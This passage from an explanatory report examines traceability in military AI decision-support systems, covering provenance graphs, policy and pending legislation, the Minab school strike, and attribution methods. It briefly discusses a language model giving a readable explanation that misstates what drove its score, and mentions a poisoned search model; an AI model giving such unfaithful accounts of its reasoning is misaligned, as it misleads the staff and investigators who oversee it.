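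Investigators usually need all three chains. Suppose a force can reconstruct the data chain for 95 per cent of its recommendations, the model chain for 90 per cent and the human chain for 80 per cent. If the gaps are independent, it can reconstruct all three for about 68 per cent (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80). In practice, many gaps would probably occur together, during jamming or after the loss of a command post. That would raise the overall percentage, but the missing records would come from the periods when an attack was most likely to have affected the advice.

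The data, model and command logs also have to be linked. For a single day, the data log may list 400 incoming reports, the model log 300 answers, and the command log 20 approved strikes. Without a shared number that links each approval to an answer and that answer to its reports, investigators can't tell which reports led to which strike, even if all three logs are complete.

### Related properties

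Policy documents use several other terms alongside traceability, sometimes as if they meant the same thing. This table illustrates each term with the example of the warehouse scored 0.90.

| Property | Meaning | In the warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can get information about how the system works | The developer discloses that the score treats all inputs as independent |
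| Explainability | A person can understand why the system gave a certain answer | The operator learns that each of the four inputs tripled the odds |
| Reproducibility | The same model gives the same answer from the same inputs | A replay gives 0.90 again |
| Auditability | An outsider can check the system and its records against a standard | An inspector can test whether every report names its original source |
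| Accountability | A particular person has to answer for the decision | The commander who approved the strike has to justify it |

A system can have any of these without being traceable. A developer may publish everything about a model's training, but if the brigade's database overwrites the model's inputs every hour, nobody can find out what data it used before a strike. A replay that returns 0.90 confirms which model and inputs produced the score, but it still counts the copied report twice.

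Accountability is especially easy to confuse with traceability because both concern responsibility. A military court can hold a commander responsible without any log from the AI-DSS. Without one, however, the court may punish the person who signed the order while the cause of the error, such as a poisoned search model, stays in use elsewhere.

### A complete log that nobody understands

A system could log every input, model version, setting and click, yet compute its score from billions of weights that nobody can interpret. Such a system is traceable and auditable but not explainable. It would meet the part of the US principle about auditable data sources, though perhaps not the part about understanding, and it would fail Anneken and colleagues' definition.

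Its log would still be valuable because investigators could use it to run the model again without the human report. The score would fall from 0.90 to 0.75, which shows that the report mattered even if nobody knows how the weights used it. Removing any one of the four inputs has the same effect, so this experiment alone would not expose the copy, and investigators would need the data chain to find it.

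The log also has to be searchable. If each question produces 2,000 lines and a brigade asks 500 questions a day, the log grows by a million lines daily. Someone reading one line a second nonstop would need more than 11 days to read one day's lines. With an index that collects the lines for one recommendation, they would need to read only 2,000, which would take about half an hour.

### A readable explanation that is false

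Suppose a language model's written explanation for classifying the warehouse as a depot cites the trucks at the dock and the intercepted message. Investigators remove both inputs and run the model again, and the score stays at 0.90. When they remove the old database record, the score falls to 0.30. The explanation is easy to understand, but it doesn't describe how the model reached its score.

The same problem can affect visual explanations. Anneken and colleagues describe a hypothetical periscope system that can't classify a fishing boat as civilian or military. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the result, shows that the boat's harpoon raised the military score, so the operator can discount it. This helps only if the heat map is accurate. If covering the harpoon left the score unchanged, the map would have pointed the operator to the wrong cause.

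A false explanation can be worse than none, because it gives the staff a reason to stop checking. It could also pass a quick review against NATO's principle that people should be able to understand AI systems. If a force can have only a log or an explanation, it should choose the log, because engineers may be able to work out an explanation later from complete records but can't recover lost inputs from an explanation.

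### Pentagon policy

The Secretary of Defense adopted the US principles in a 2020 memo, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 14 October 2026. The Deputy Secretary reaffirmed them in a May 2021 memo, which set out six "tenets" for putting them into practice, covering matters such as governance, troops' trust and requirements for developers. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

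In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said the department had signalled that its staff should follow the tenets, but that the 2021 memo is "not a department instruction". A project manager who ignores the tenets may have to explain why to a superior. A contractor has no duty to keep traceable records unless the contract requires it.

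Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023, is firmer. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and it calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. But it applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out or rank possible targets for an operator, so the directive may cover a recommendation program built into a rocket launcher. The same program on a headquarters server, with no weapon attached, would generally fall outside the directive, even if its target list went to the same launcher.

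According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI first" force, sets new timelines, and directs the department to measure how new AI affects its missions. It also redefines part of responsible AI to mean using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This shows that the Pentagon can change the meaning of responsible AI with a new memo, without a vote in Congress. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that the strategy directed the department's AI office to align existing guidance with it. GAO still lists the 2020 principles and 2021 tenets among the department's guidance, so the strategy did not abolish them.

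### Rules in Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's Ministry of Defence published five principles for AI in 2022. One requires that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means for this. In November 2024 the ministry added Joint Service Publication 936, whose first part contains mandatory directions for staff. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it applies to AI across defence and so covers decision support. But it is internal policy, so the ministry can rewrite it, and it gives outsiders no right to see a record.

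NATO's principles are a political commitment by the member states. Each member has to turn them into its own rules and contracts, and NATO can't fine one that doesn't. The principles may matter most when allies share a system, because a country that supplies intelligence can ask its partners how they will record their use of it.

The European Union's AI Act contains the most specific logging duty. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers and users generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. These requirements cover much of the data and human chains but don't mention the model version.

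The act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the use, so a company that sells the same image-search program to armies and border police must meet the rules for the police version. An army that uses the program only for military work does not have to keep the logs. The company may find it easier to leave the logging function in both versions, and the army would then only need to switch it on.

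### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict binds states more strongly than any of these policies, but it doesn't mention logs. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

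Whether a commander can feasibly verify a target depends partly on the software. If he has six hours and can open the list of sources behind the warehouse's score in ten minutes, checking it is clearly feasible. If the AI-DSS discarded the list before sending the score, he may truthfully say that he had no way to check. A badly designed system could therefore lower the standard its user has to meet. One counterargument is that those who plan attacks must also choose tools that allow verification, but no treaty explicitly requires this.

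States also have to investigate possible war crimes. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require them to search for people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious war crimes, and bring them to trial. Pentagon rules require units to report possible violations of the law of war. An honest mistake after reasonable checks is usually not a war crime, so these duties do not guarantee a full technical investigation of every mistaken strike.

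Courts judge a commander by the information that was reasonably available at the time, not by what people learned later. A record of what the system displayed before a strike could therefore help either the prosecution or the defense. It could show that the commander ignored a warning that patients were at the target, or that the system never displayed one.

### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, about one AI project each to see how the department's tenets work in practice. The projects included programs that recognise targets and agents that carry out tasks. According to EconoTimes, the survey ran from June to August 2025, and GAO updated its project summaries with information up to March 2026.

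Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while seven said that someone would. Six had identified risks in operational use. All ten organisations had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

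Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of these answers. An official who doesn't know about future monitoring has not decided against it. But monitoring is much easier to build in early than to add later, because a team that starts monitoring after deployment has little to examine if developers haven't saved inputs and outputs in a usable form.

The sample was also small. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials believed the true number was higher. Even if GAO had chosen its ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent of all projects. GAO cautions that the results can't be generalised. The answers also don't show whether anyone could trace a single recommendation back to its sources.

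Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the review, reports written comments in which the Air Force said its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics. The model chain can then be traced only as far as the supplier. The Marine Corps said that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where forces do much of their targeting work.

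Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office that should help with such problems had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished in April. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had made neither change by 22 October.

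### Bills before Congress

Congress could replace these memos with law, mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual act that sets defence policy. In July, the House passed its fiscal 2027 version by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A Senate committee approved a version with more rules on military AI than the House's, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says it is uncertain whether those rules will reach final passage. Apart from those rules, the Senate text largely supports the Pentagon's plans for generative AI and agents.

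As of 1 December 2026, the act was not law. On 17 November, the two chambers still had to agree on a common text, and their biggest disputes were about total spending and Iran (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). At the end of the month, legislators were still trying to add limits on chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The act will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January, after which Democrats will control both chambers.

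The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, would go further than Directive 3000.09. According to her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), the bill would require realistic operational tests and written approval from a very senior official for "high-consequence" uses of AI. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) lists support for lethal targeting among these uses, so the bill would probably cover an AI-DSS that ranks targets.

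The bill went to the Armed Services Committee the day Gillibrand introduced it. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the bill had no other sponsors then and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the NDAA. Those parts had a better chance of passing as amendments than in a separate vote, but none of the bill's requirements is law yet.

Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks have also proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which was still a proposal in October. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would cover AI suppliers with Pentagon deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate.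 They would also have to report security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours and serious vulnerabilities within seven days. The bill would strengthen the model chain but would not require a record of individual recommendations.

Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act comes closest to requiring traceability. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, the bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of decision-making and target selection for people to review after an attack. The Pentagon would also have to repeat its reviews after significant changes to the AI. However, the bill applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a separate AI-DSS might fall outside it for the same reason it falls outside Directive 3000.09.

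### Whether existing law is enough

The Pentagon maintains that people already make the decisions and existing rules already bind them. MeriTalk reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has said human operators remain responsible for decisions on the use of force. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon replied that its guidelines already prohibit AI from deciding on its own to kill a target, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. On this view, a commander has the same legal duties whether he uses a language model or a paper map, so a special law for one kind of tool is unnecessary.

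Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth adds an argument about speed. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delay is a disadvantage if an opponent is using similar tools. Detailed laws can also become outdated, because a duty to store one kind of file may be useless when the next model works differently. And a central archive of every recommendation would be a very attractive target for spies.

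Critics want duties set in law, so that a future defense secretary can't remove them with a memo. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for safeguards in the fiscal 2027 NDAA to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who introduced a separate bill in March, argues that the dispute with Anthropic might not have happened if the Pentagon's existing limits had been law. The critics also have some Republican support. Military Times quotes congressman Don Bacon, who said in 2025 that the department has enough principles but too little clarity about "who is responsible for what".

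The Pentagon argues more convincingly about who decides than about what happens after a mistake. In the warehouse example, the commander who makes the decision may meet every legal duty and still hit a clinic. He has to answer for the strike, but being responsible doesn't give him or the investigators the information they need to explain it.

The objections about speed and secrecy are reasons to keep a legal duty narrow. It could require a record of the sources, model version and approval for each recommendation to use force, and let the Pentagon choose the format. If each record takes 5 kilobytes and a division produces 10,000 a day, the records take up 50 megabytes a day, or about 18 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Sending a day's records over a link of 10 kilobits a second would take about 11 hours, so they would usually have to wait for a faster link. The force would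 also have to keep the original images and messages, which need much more space, because a list of sources is of limited use without the sources.

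## Tracing a recommendation back to its data

A list of sources does not show how the sources depend on one another. The list for the warehouse that scored 0.90 would have four entries and look complete, although one of them is a copy of another. To reveal the copy, the system also has to record where each source got its information. Computer scientists call a record of these links a provenance graph.

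### Entities, activities and agents

The best-known standard for such graphs is PROV, published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. PROV describes the history of data in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with fixed content, such as an image or one version of a database record. An activity, such as a drone flight or a database search, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

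The links record which entities an activity used, which activity generated an entity, which entity derives from another, and which agent took part. One agent can also act on behalf of another, which connects a program to the officer who ran it. Working backward from the recommendation, the history of the warehouse's score might look like this:

1. The AI-DSS (an agent) produced the recommendation (an entity) in a scoring run (an activity), on behalf of the operator.
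2. The scoring run used a label for a drone image, a translated radio message, a human report and a database record.
3. A vision model produced the label from an image that a drone crew took that morning.
4. An interpreter translated the message from a recording that a listening post made the day before.
5. An officer wrote the human report at his desk, with the database record as his only source.
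6. A clerk created the database record in 2017 from the notes of a survey team that had visited the warehouse.

The copying is visible here because the graph links the human report to the database record.

PROV also has rules about order. For example, an activity can't use an entity before that entity exists. If a report from 09:00 cites an image from 11:00, software can flag the contradiction, though someone still has to find out whether a clock was wrong or a person falsified the history.

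The PROV standard provides a vocabulary, and each force has to decide what to record with it. PROV has fields for when activities start and end but no scale for source reliability, so a force has to add its own fields for that.

### What each record needs

The human report and the database record might have the following entries. All the details are invented.

| Field | Human report | Database record |
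|---|---|---|
| Source | Officer at brigade headquarters | Survey team |
| Time of observation | None, because the officer never saw the warehouse | 12 June 2017 |
| Time of entry | 4 May 2026, 16:20 | 30 June 2017 |
| Processing steps | The officer typed the report from the database record | A clerk copied the team's paper form |
| Confidence | Source usually reliable, content probably true | Source fairly reliable, content possibly true |
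| Labels | Secret, allies may see it | Secret, national use only |

Software can fill in the time of entry automatically, but the time of observation has to come from the observer or the sensor. If the software fills an empty observation field with the time of entry, a fact from 2017 will look as if someone checked it in May 2026. The staff need both times because the time of observation shows how old the evidence is, and the time of entry lets investigators establish what the database contained on the day of a decision.

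The record of processing steps should include every change to the content, even those that seem harmless. For example, rounding a latitude to three decimal places can move a point by up to 55 metres, which may be enough to put it on the building next door. If the rounding is recorded, an investigator can go back to the original coordinates.

NATO forces usually grade the reliability of the source and the credibility of the content separately, because a reliable source may pass on a false rumour. The highest grade for content means other sources confirm it. A copied report can wrongly earn this grade if the grader compares it with the record it came from. In the table, the copy already has better grades than the original, although the officer added no information. A model's confidence score measures neither source reliability nor content credibility, so it needs its own field.

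The labels specify who may see the data and under what conditions. They are useful only if they stay attached to the data. NATO's STANAG 4774 sets a format for confidentiality labels, and STANAG 4778 describes how to bind labels and other metadata to the data. In a strong binding, the sender signs the hash of the content and the label together. If somebody then changes the date of observation from 2017 to 2026, the signature no longer matches.

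Binding does not help when an officer retypes a sentence or pastes it into a slide, because the new text has no label. In the example, information for national use has reached allies this way. A text editor could reduce the problem by attaching the original's identifying number to every pasted passage, but it could not detect retyping.

Secrecy can also hide the fact that two reports come from the same source. Suppose two agencies run the same informant under different code names. Their reports look independent to a brigade that isn't allowed to know who the informant is. A central office with access to both files could label the two reports with the same arbitrary number, so the brigade's software would treat them as one source without revealing the informant's identity.

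### Two sources that are one

In circular reporting, one claim reaches an analyst by several routes, so it appears to have independent confirmation. Software can look for this by following the links from each input back to an original observation. The image traces back to the drone's camera and the radio message to a transmission, while the human report and the database record both trace back to the survey team's visit. The four inputs therefore have only three origins, and counting the visit once lowers the score to 0.75.

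This works only if the graph contains the link, which may be missing if the officer didn't mention the record. An access log can help, but it can be ambiguous. If he opened the database record at 16:02 and filed his report at 16:20, he may have copied the record or compared it with what he had seen that morning.

The software can allow for both explanations. Suppose an officer who visits a warehouse reports "depot" at 60 per cent of depots and 20 per cent of other warehouses, while an officer who copies always repeats the record. If copying and visiting are equally likely, then where the record lists a depot, the officer will report "depot" at 80 per cent of real depots and 60 per cent of other warehouses. The software should therefore multiply the odds by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, instead of 3. The score is then 0.80, so an even chance of copying removes most of the report's value.

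The problem gets worse when a copy changes the original. Suppose a clerk reads the human report and marks the database record "confirmed, May 2026". The record now looks recent and well supported, although nobody has visited the warehouse since 2017. In PROV, the old and new versions are separate entities, and the graph would show that the new version derives from the report, which derives from the old version. A database that overwrites the old version destroys this evidence.

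The links can also be used in the other direction, to find everything that relied on a bad source. In May 2002, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued a notice that an Iraqi defector who had described mobile biological weapons laboratories was a fabricator. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the agency had not recalled his original report. His claim still went into the national intelligence estimate of October 2002 and Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003, where it seemed to support another source, who also turned out to be a fabricator. If each report had been linked to the documents that used it, a system could have automatically sent the notice to the people who wrote those documents.

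### The age of the evidence

A recommendation should show the date of the oldest observation it depends on. Many screens show only the latest update, which can be misleading. The warehouse's entry might read "updated today" because of the drone image, but this image shows only trucks at a loading dock. The claim that the building stores ammunition dates from 2017. It would be better to date each claim.

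The score should also change as the evidence gets older. If *s* is the chance that a building has kept the same use since the observation, a simple formula is:

P(military now) = s × P(military then) + (1 − s) × base rate

The base rate is the share of buildings in the area that are military, and the formula assumes that an old observation gives no information about a building that has since changed use. Suppose a survey made an analyst 95 per cent sure in 2017 that a building was a barracks, 5 per cent of such buildings change use each year, and the base rate is 10 per cent. After nine years, the chance that the building's use has not changed, *s*, is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. The probability that it is a barracks has fallen to 0.63 × 0.95 + 0.37 × 0.10, or about 0.64, but a database that does not account for changes of use will still show 0.95.

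The yearly rate at which buildings change use is hard to estimate, but even a very low rate matters on a long target list. If one military building in 1,000 changes use each year, a list of 1,000 such buildings with ten-year-old records will contain about ten whose recorded use is out of date, even if nobody has falsified a record.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Amnesty International's count of 156 dead,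 including 120 children, and Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. In July, AP (2026) reported there was still no complete list of the dead.

The school building once stood inside a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Military Times reports that Amnesty found from satellite images that a wall had separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. The school was less than 100 yards from an IRGC naval installation and had its own website and active social media accounts. The satellite images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to The New Indian Express's summary of an investigation that Bloomberg published in September 2026.

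An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says the tool was not linked to the official target database. The note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times but did not update its entry, which still described it as a military facility.

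The DIA oversees the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its planned replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is meant to automate much of this work but is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database, according to The Decoder. GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

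The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the wall appeared. Newer images would have helped, but the old ones may already have shown a separate building with its own entrance. Someone who opens an image to confirm an entry labeled "military facility" may not look for signs of another use, such as a playground.

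The targeting platform contained warnings about old records. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a July CNN report in which three people familiar with the matter described alerts calling for new checks. Senior commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets, including the data on the IRGC site beside the school, was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated records on mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached all the fixed sites.

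This order makes sense for a force that wants to hit as many of its targets as possible, since a launcher's old position is probably wrong and a building's is probably right. It protects civilians less well. A missile aimed at a launcher that has left will often hit empty ground, but a building that has changed use may be full of people. A better order would rank records by the chance that they are wrong multiplied by the harm an error would do.

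Planners also had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets after diplomatic talks collapsed, and US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Maven Smart System's recommended targets for the first day included the school's site. Maven had also cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

The New Indian Express describes several later human reviews, by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders. Confidence that the site was military remained high throughout. That many reviewers would have been a strong safeguard if they had worked independently. Suppose five reviewers each have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that a building is no longer military. The chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if all five only check that the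 target matches the same database entry, none of them will notice. Their agreement then has the same weakness as the human report that agreed with the database record about the warehouse.

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or an attack on the neighbouring base as the cause of the damage. This finding makes an error in the target data much more likely than a fault in the weapon.

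### An unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon has not released its findings. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that the first two stages of a standard damage assessment took less than a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official told Cohen that a separate inquiry by an officer from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was meant to replace this stage. That officer submitted a report in April, and Central Command held on to it. The official attributed the delay to a need for further examination, because the failures went back years.

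EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report of 15 October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. No release had appeared in the news by 3 December.

President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us," and said he had not read the Pentagon's report, according to AP. As Cohen notes, Trump later conceded to Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike. The State Department rejected the UN mission's report, which also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

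The evidence is therefore stronger for some steps than for others. Anyone with the satellite images can check the wall and the separate entrance, and the school's website was public. The 2019 note, the missing link to the database, the bypassed alerts and Maven's recommendation rest on what officials told reporters, mostly anonymously.

Those accounts also need a check for circular reporting. The New Indian Express and Hindustan Times both summarise Bloomberg. The Decoder cites the Los Angeles Times but says the DIA was replying to Bloomberg, which suggests that the Los Angeles Times printed a Bloomberg story. Straight Arrow News and Aydogan both summarise CNN. These five articles about the errors behind the strike are probably based on reporting by two news organisations, whose unnamed sources may overlap. Two separate teams of reporters are still much better than one, and both describe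 information about the site that never reached the main database.

It remains unclear what the database entry said. Washington Post (2026) reported in March that officials had mistaken the building for an arms depot, and one of its sources recalled confusion about why the site was on the target list. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, from the same month, refers to outdated information about a nearby naval base. The two descriptions could come from different entries or from different people's memories of the same one. A published copy of the entry, with its date and author, would settle the question.

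### Software, data and people

Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as quoted by Hindustan Times. It also said there is no evidence its software was at fault.

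Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI, because they had given Maven stale data. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Former general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision, though this is not a finding of the inquiry.

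These positions conflict less than they seem to. None of these people claims that Maven reclassified a school as a military facility, and all the accounts trace the error to a wrong entry that people had failed to correct. But if officers thought Maven would check the age and consistency of its inputs, and Palantir thought this was the military's job, then neither took responsibility for a necessary check. Even if the original error was entirely human, the software could have made it harder to catch by showing an old entry on a modern screen with hundreds of others. It therefore matters whether Maven displayed the entry's date, but this is not clear from the public accounts.

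Two other checks might have caught the error. US doctrine includes target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether it took place. Central Command also had a team that assessed risks to civilians. The Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one, and according to Bloomberg's sources, nobody from it reviewed the site. A specialist looking for signs of civilian life would have had a better chance of finding the school's website than someone confirming a military target.

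Straight Arrow News notes that Central Command later refilled a handful of the posts to help with the war. Palantir has built functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would rule it out. These functions address the right problem, but there are no public figures for how many errors they find or false alarms they raise. The accounts of these changes also don't mention a new link between the tool that contained the 2019 note and the target database.

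### A valid path to a wrong record

If Central Command had kept a perfect provenance graph, investigators could have traced the recommendation to Maven's ranking, then to the entry in the target database, and then to the observations behind that entry. Every hash and signature could have been valid, and every person could have had authority for each step, even though the entry was wrong.

Such a graph would still have let investigators find the entry within minutes and identify every other target that relied on observations of a similar age. Commanders who were still launching strikes needed that information. Instead, according to Cohen's sources, Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned from interviews.

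Before the strike, the most useful part of the graph would have been the date of observation. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders had already set aside a warning that such records were old. A warning about a specific building might have been harder to dismiss than an alert that thousands of records need review. For example, "Last observed as military before the wall was built" identifies one building and gives a reason to look at it again. This would work only if somebody had linked the wall to the entry, so it depends on the same missing note.

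A common measure of traceability would not detect the problem. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri et al., 2026) outlines a system of AI agents for Brazil's armed forces and proposes measuring its traceability as the share of recommendations that come with a complete chain of evidence to their sources. This is a sensible test of record-keeping, because a system that saves no sources would fail it. But a recommendation to strike the Minab school could still pass, because its chain could be complete without the analyst's note.

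### Finding what was left out

A provenance graph shows what a system used. The 2019 note did not contribute to the recommendation, so the graph would contain no link to it. Investigators would need other records to find out that the note existed and why it had no effect.

| Why a contrary note had no effect | What would reveal the reason |
|---|---|
| Nobody wrote one | A new observation, or a comparison with outside sources |
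| The system did not search the database with the note | A list of the databases that it did and did not search |
| The search covered the database but missed the note | A second search by location instead of name |
| The search found the note, but the software ranked it too low | A stored list of all the results in order |
| A person read the note and rejected it | A record of the decision and the reason |

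According to public accounts, the main explanation for Minab is the missing connection between databases. The analyst had done the work, but Maven never received the note, so better ranking or a better language model would not have helped.

PROV can represent part of this if the software records each search as a separate activity. The graph would then include the question, the databases searched and all the results, even those the model did not use. This takes more space than a list of the final sources, but the IDs of 200 results need only a few kilobytes.

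Searching by location is important because the same place often has several names. A target list may use the number of a military compound, while an analyst's note uses the name of a school. A search for everything within 100 metres of the aim point would find both if the note included coordinates. In a crowded city, the same search might return notes about dozens of other buildings, so the staff would have to choose the distance carefully.

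Software can also compare targets with public sources, such as online maps. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that such an automatic check could flag anomalies for people to review. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian buildings, and the program flags 9 of them along with 5 per cent of the 990 correct targets. The staff would receive about 59 flags, and one civilian building would remain on the list unflagged. At half an hour per flag, six analysts could finish the review in about five hours, which is feasible even when planners have only a few days.

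Such a check could reveal the targets if the force sends 1,000 coordinates to a commercial map service shortly before an attack, so the force should download the maps in advance. An opponent could also mark a real depot as a school, so a flag should lead to a closer look instead of automatically removing the target.

A force can test its system for omissions before a war. In an exercise, the organisers could plant 50 notes that each contradict a target entry, spreading them across different databases, including old and poorly connected ones. If 35 of the notes reach the decision-maker, the system has found 70 per cent of them, and the organisers can trace the other 15 to learn where they stopped. This figure would complement the one Braga and colleagues propose, because a system could give complete sources for every recommendation and still miss most of the planted notes.

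The screen should also show what each search covered. "No sign of civilian use" could mean that an analyst studied the building yesterday or that the software found nothing in the only database it could reach. "No sign of civilian use in four of six databases, latest image from 2019" gives the staff a reason to ask someone to search the other two.

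## Tracing a recommendation through the model

A provenance graph can show that four inputs led to the warehouse's score of 0.90 and that two of them share an origin, but not how much each input affected the score. One model might rely almost entirely on the drone image while another ignores it, and the graph would list the same sources for both. If one of those sources turns out to be false, the staff need to know whether the recommendation still holds.

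### Removing one input at a time

The most direct test is to remove an input and run the model again. With the simple formula from the warehouse example, this lowers the score to 0.75 whichever input is missing, but a language model may combine the inputs differently. Suppose one receives the same four inputs, also arrives at 0.90, and gives these scores when investigators remove some of them:

| Inputs the model receives | Score |
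|---|---|
| All four | 0.90 |
| All except the human report | 0.90 |
| All except the database record | 0.90 |
| Only the drone image and the radio message | 0.40 |

Removing either document alone does not change the score, but together they raise it from 0.40 to 0.90. This model needs to find the claim only once, so either document is enough. Investigators who removed only one input at a time would wrongly conclude that the score depended on the image and the radio message.

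The Shapley value avoids this mistake. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. To calculate it, software adds the inputs in every possible order, measures how much each one changes the score when added, and averages those changes for each input. Whichever of the two documents is added first raises the score by 0.50 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

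This division is fair, but staff could easily misread it. Someone who sees a contribution of 0.25 may expect the score to drop to 0.65 without the human report, but it would stay at 0.90. The number of combinations also doubles with each added input, from 16 for four inputs to more than a million for 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the full calculation is feasible only for a small number of documents. It also assumes that the documents are independent, which is unrealistic when one search has collected them all for the same question.

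A solution that takes less computation is to use the provenance graph. If the graph shows that the human report derives from the database record, the software can treat them as one group, remove both, and find the drop to 0.40 with one extra run.

### ContextCite

A language model may receive hundreds of sentences with a question, too many to test every combination. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effect of each sentence from a few dozen random removals:

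1. The software splits the documents into sentences.
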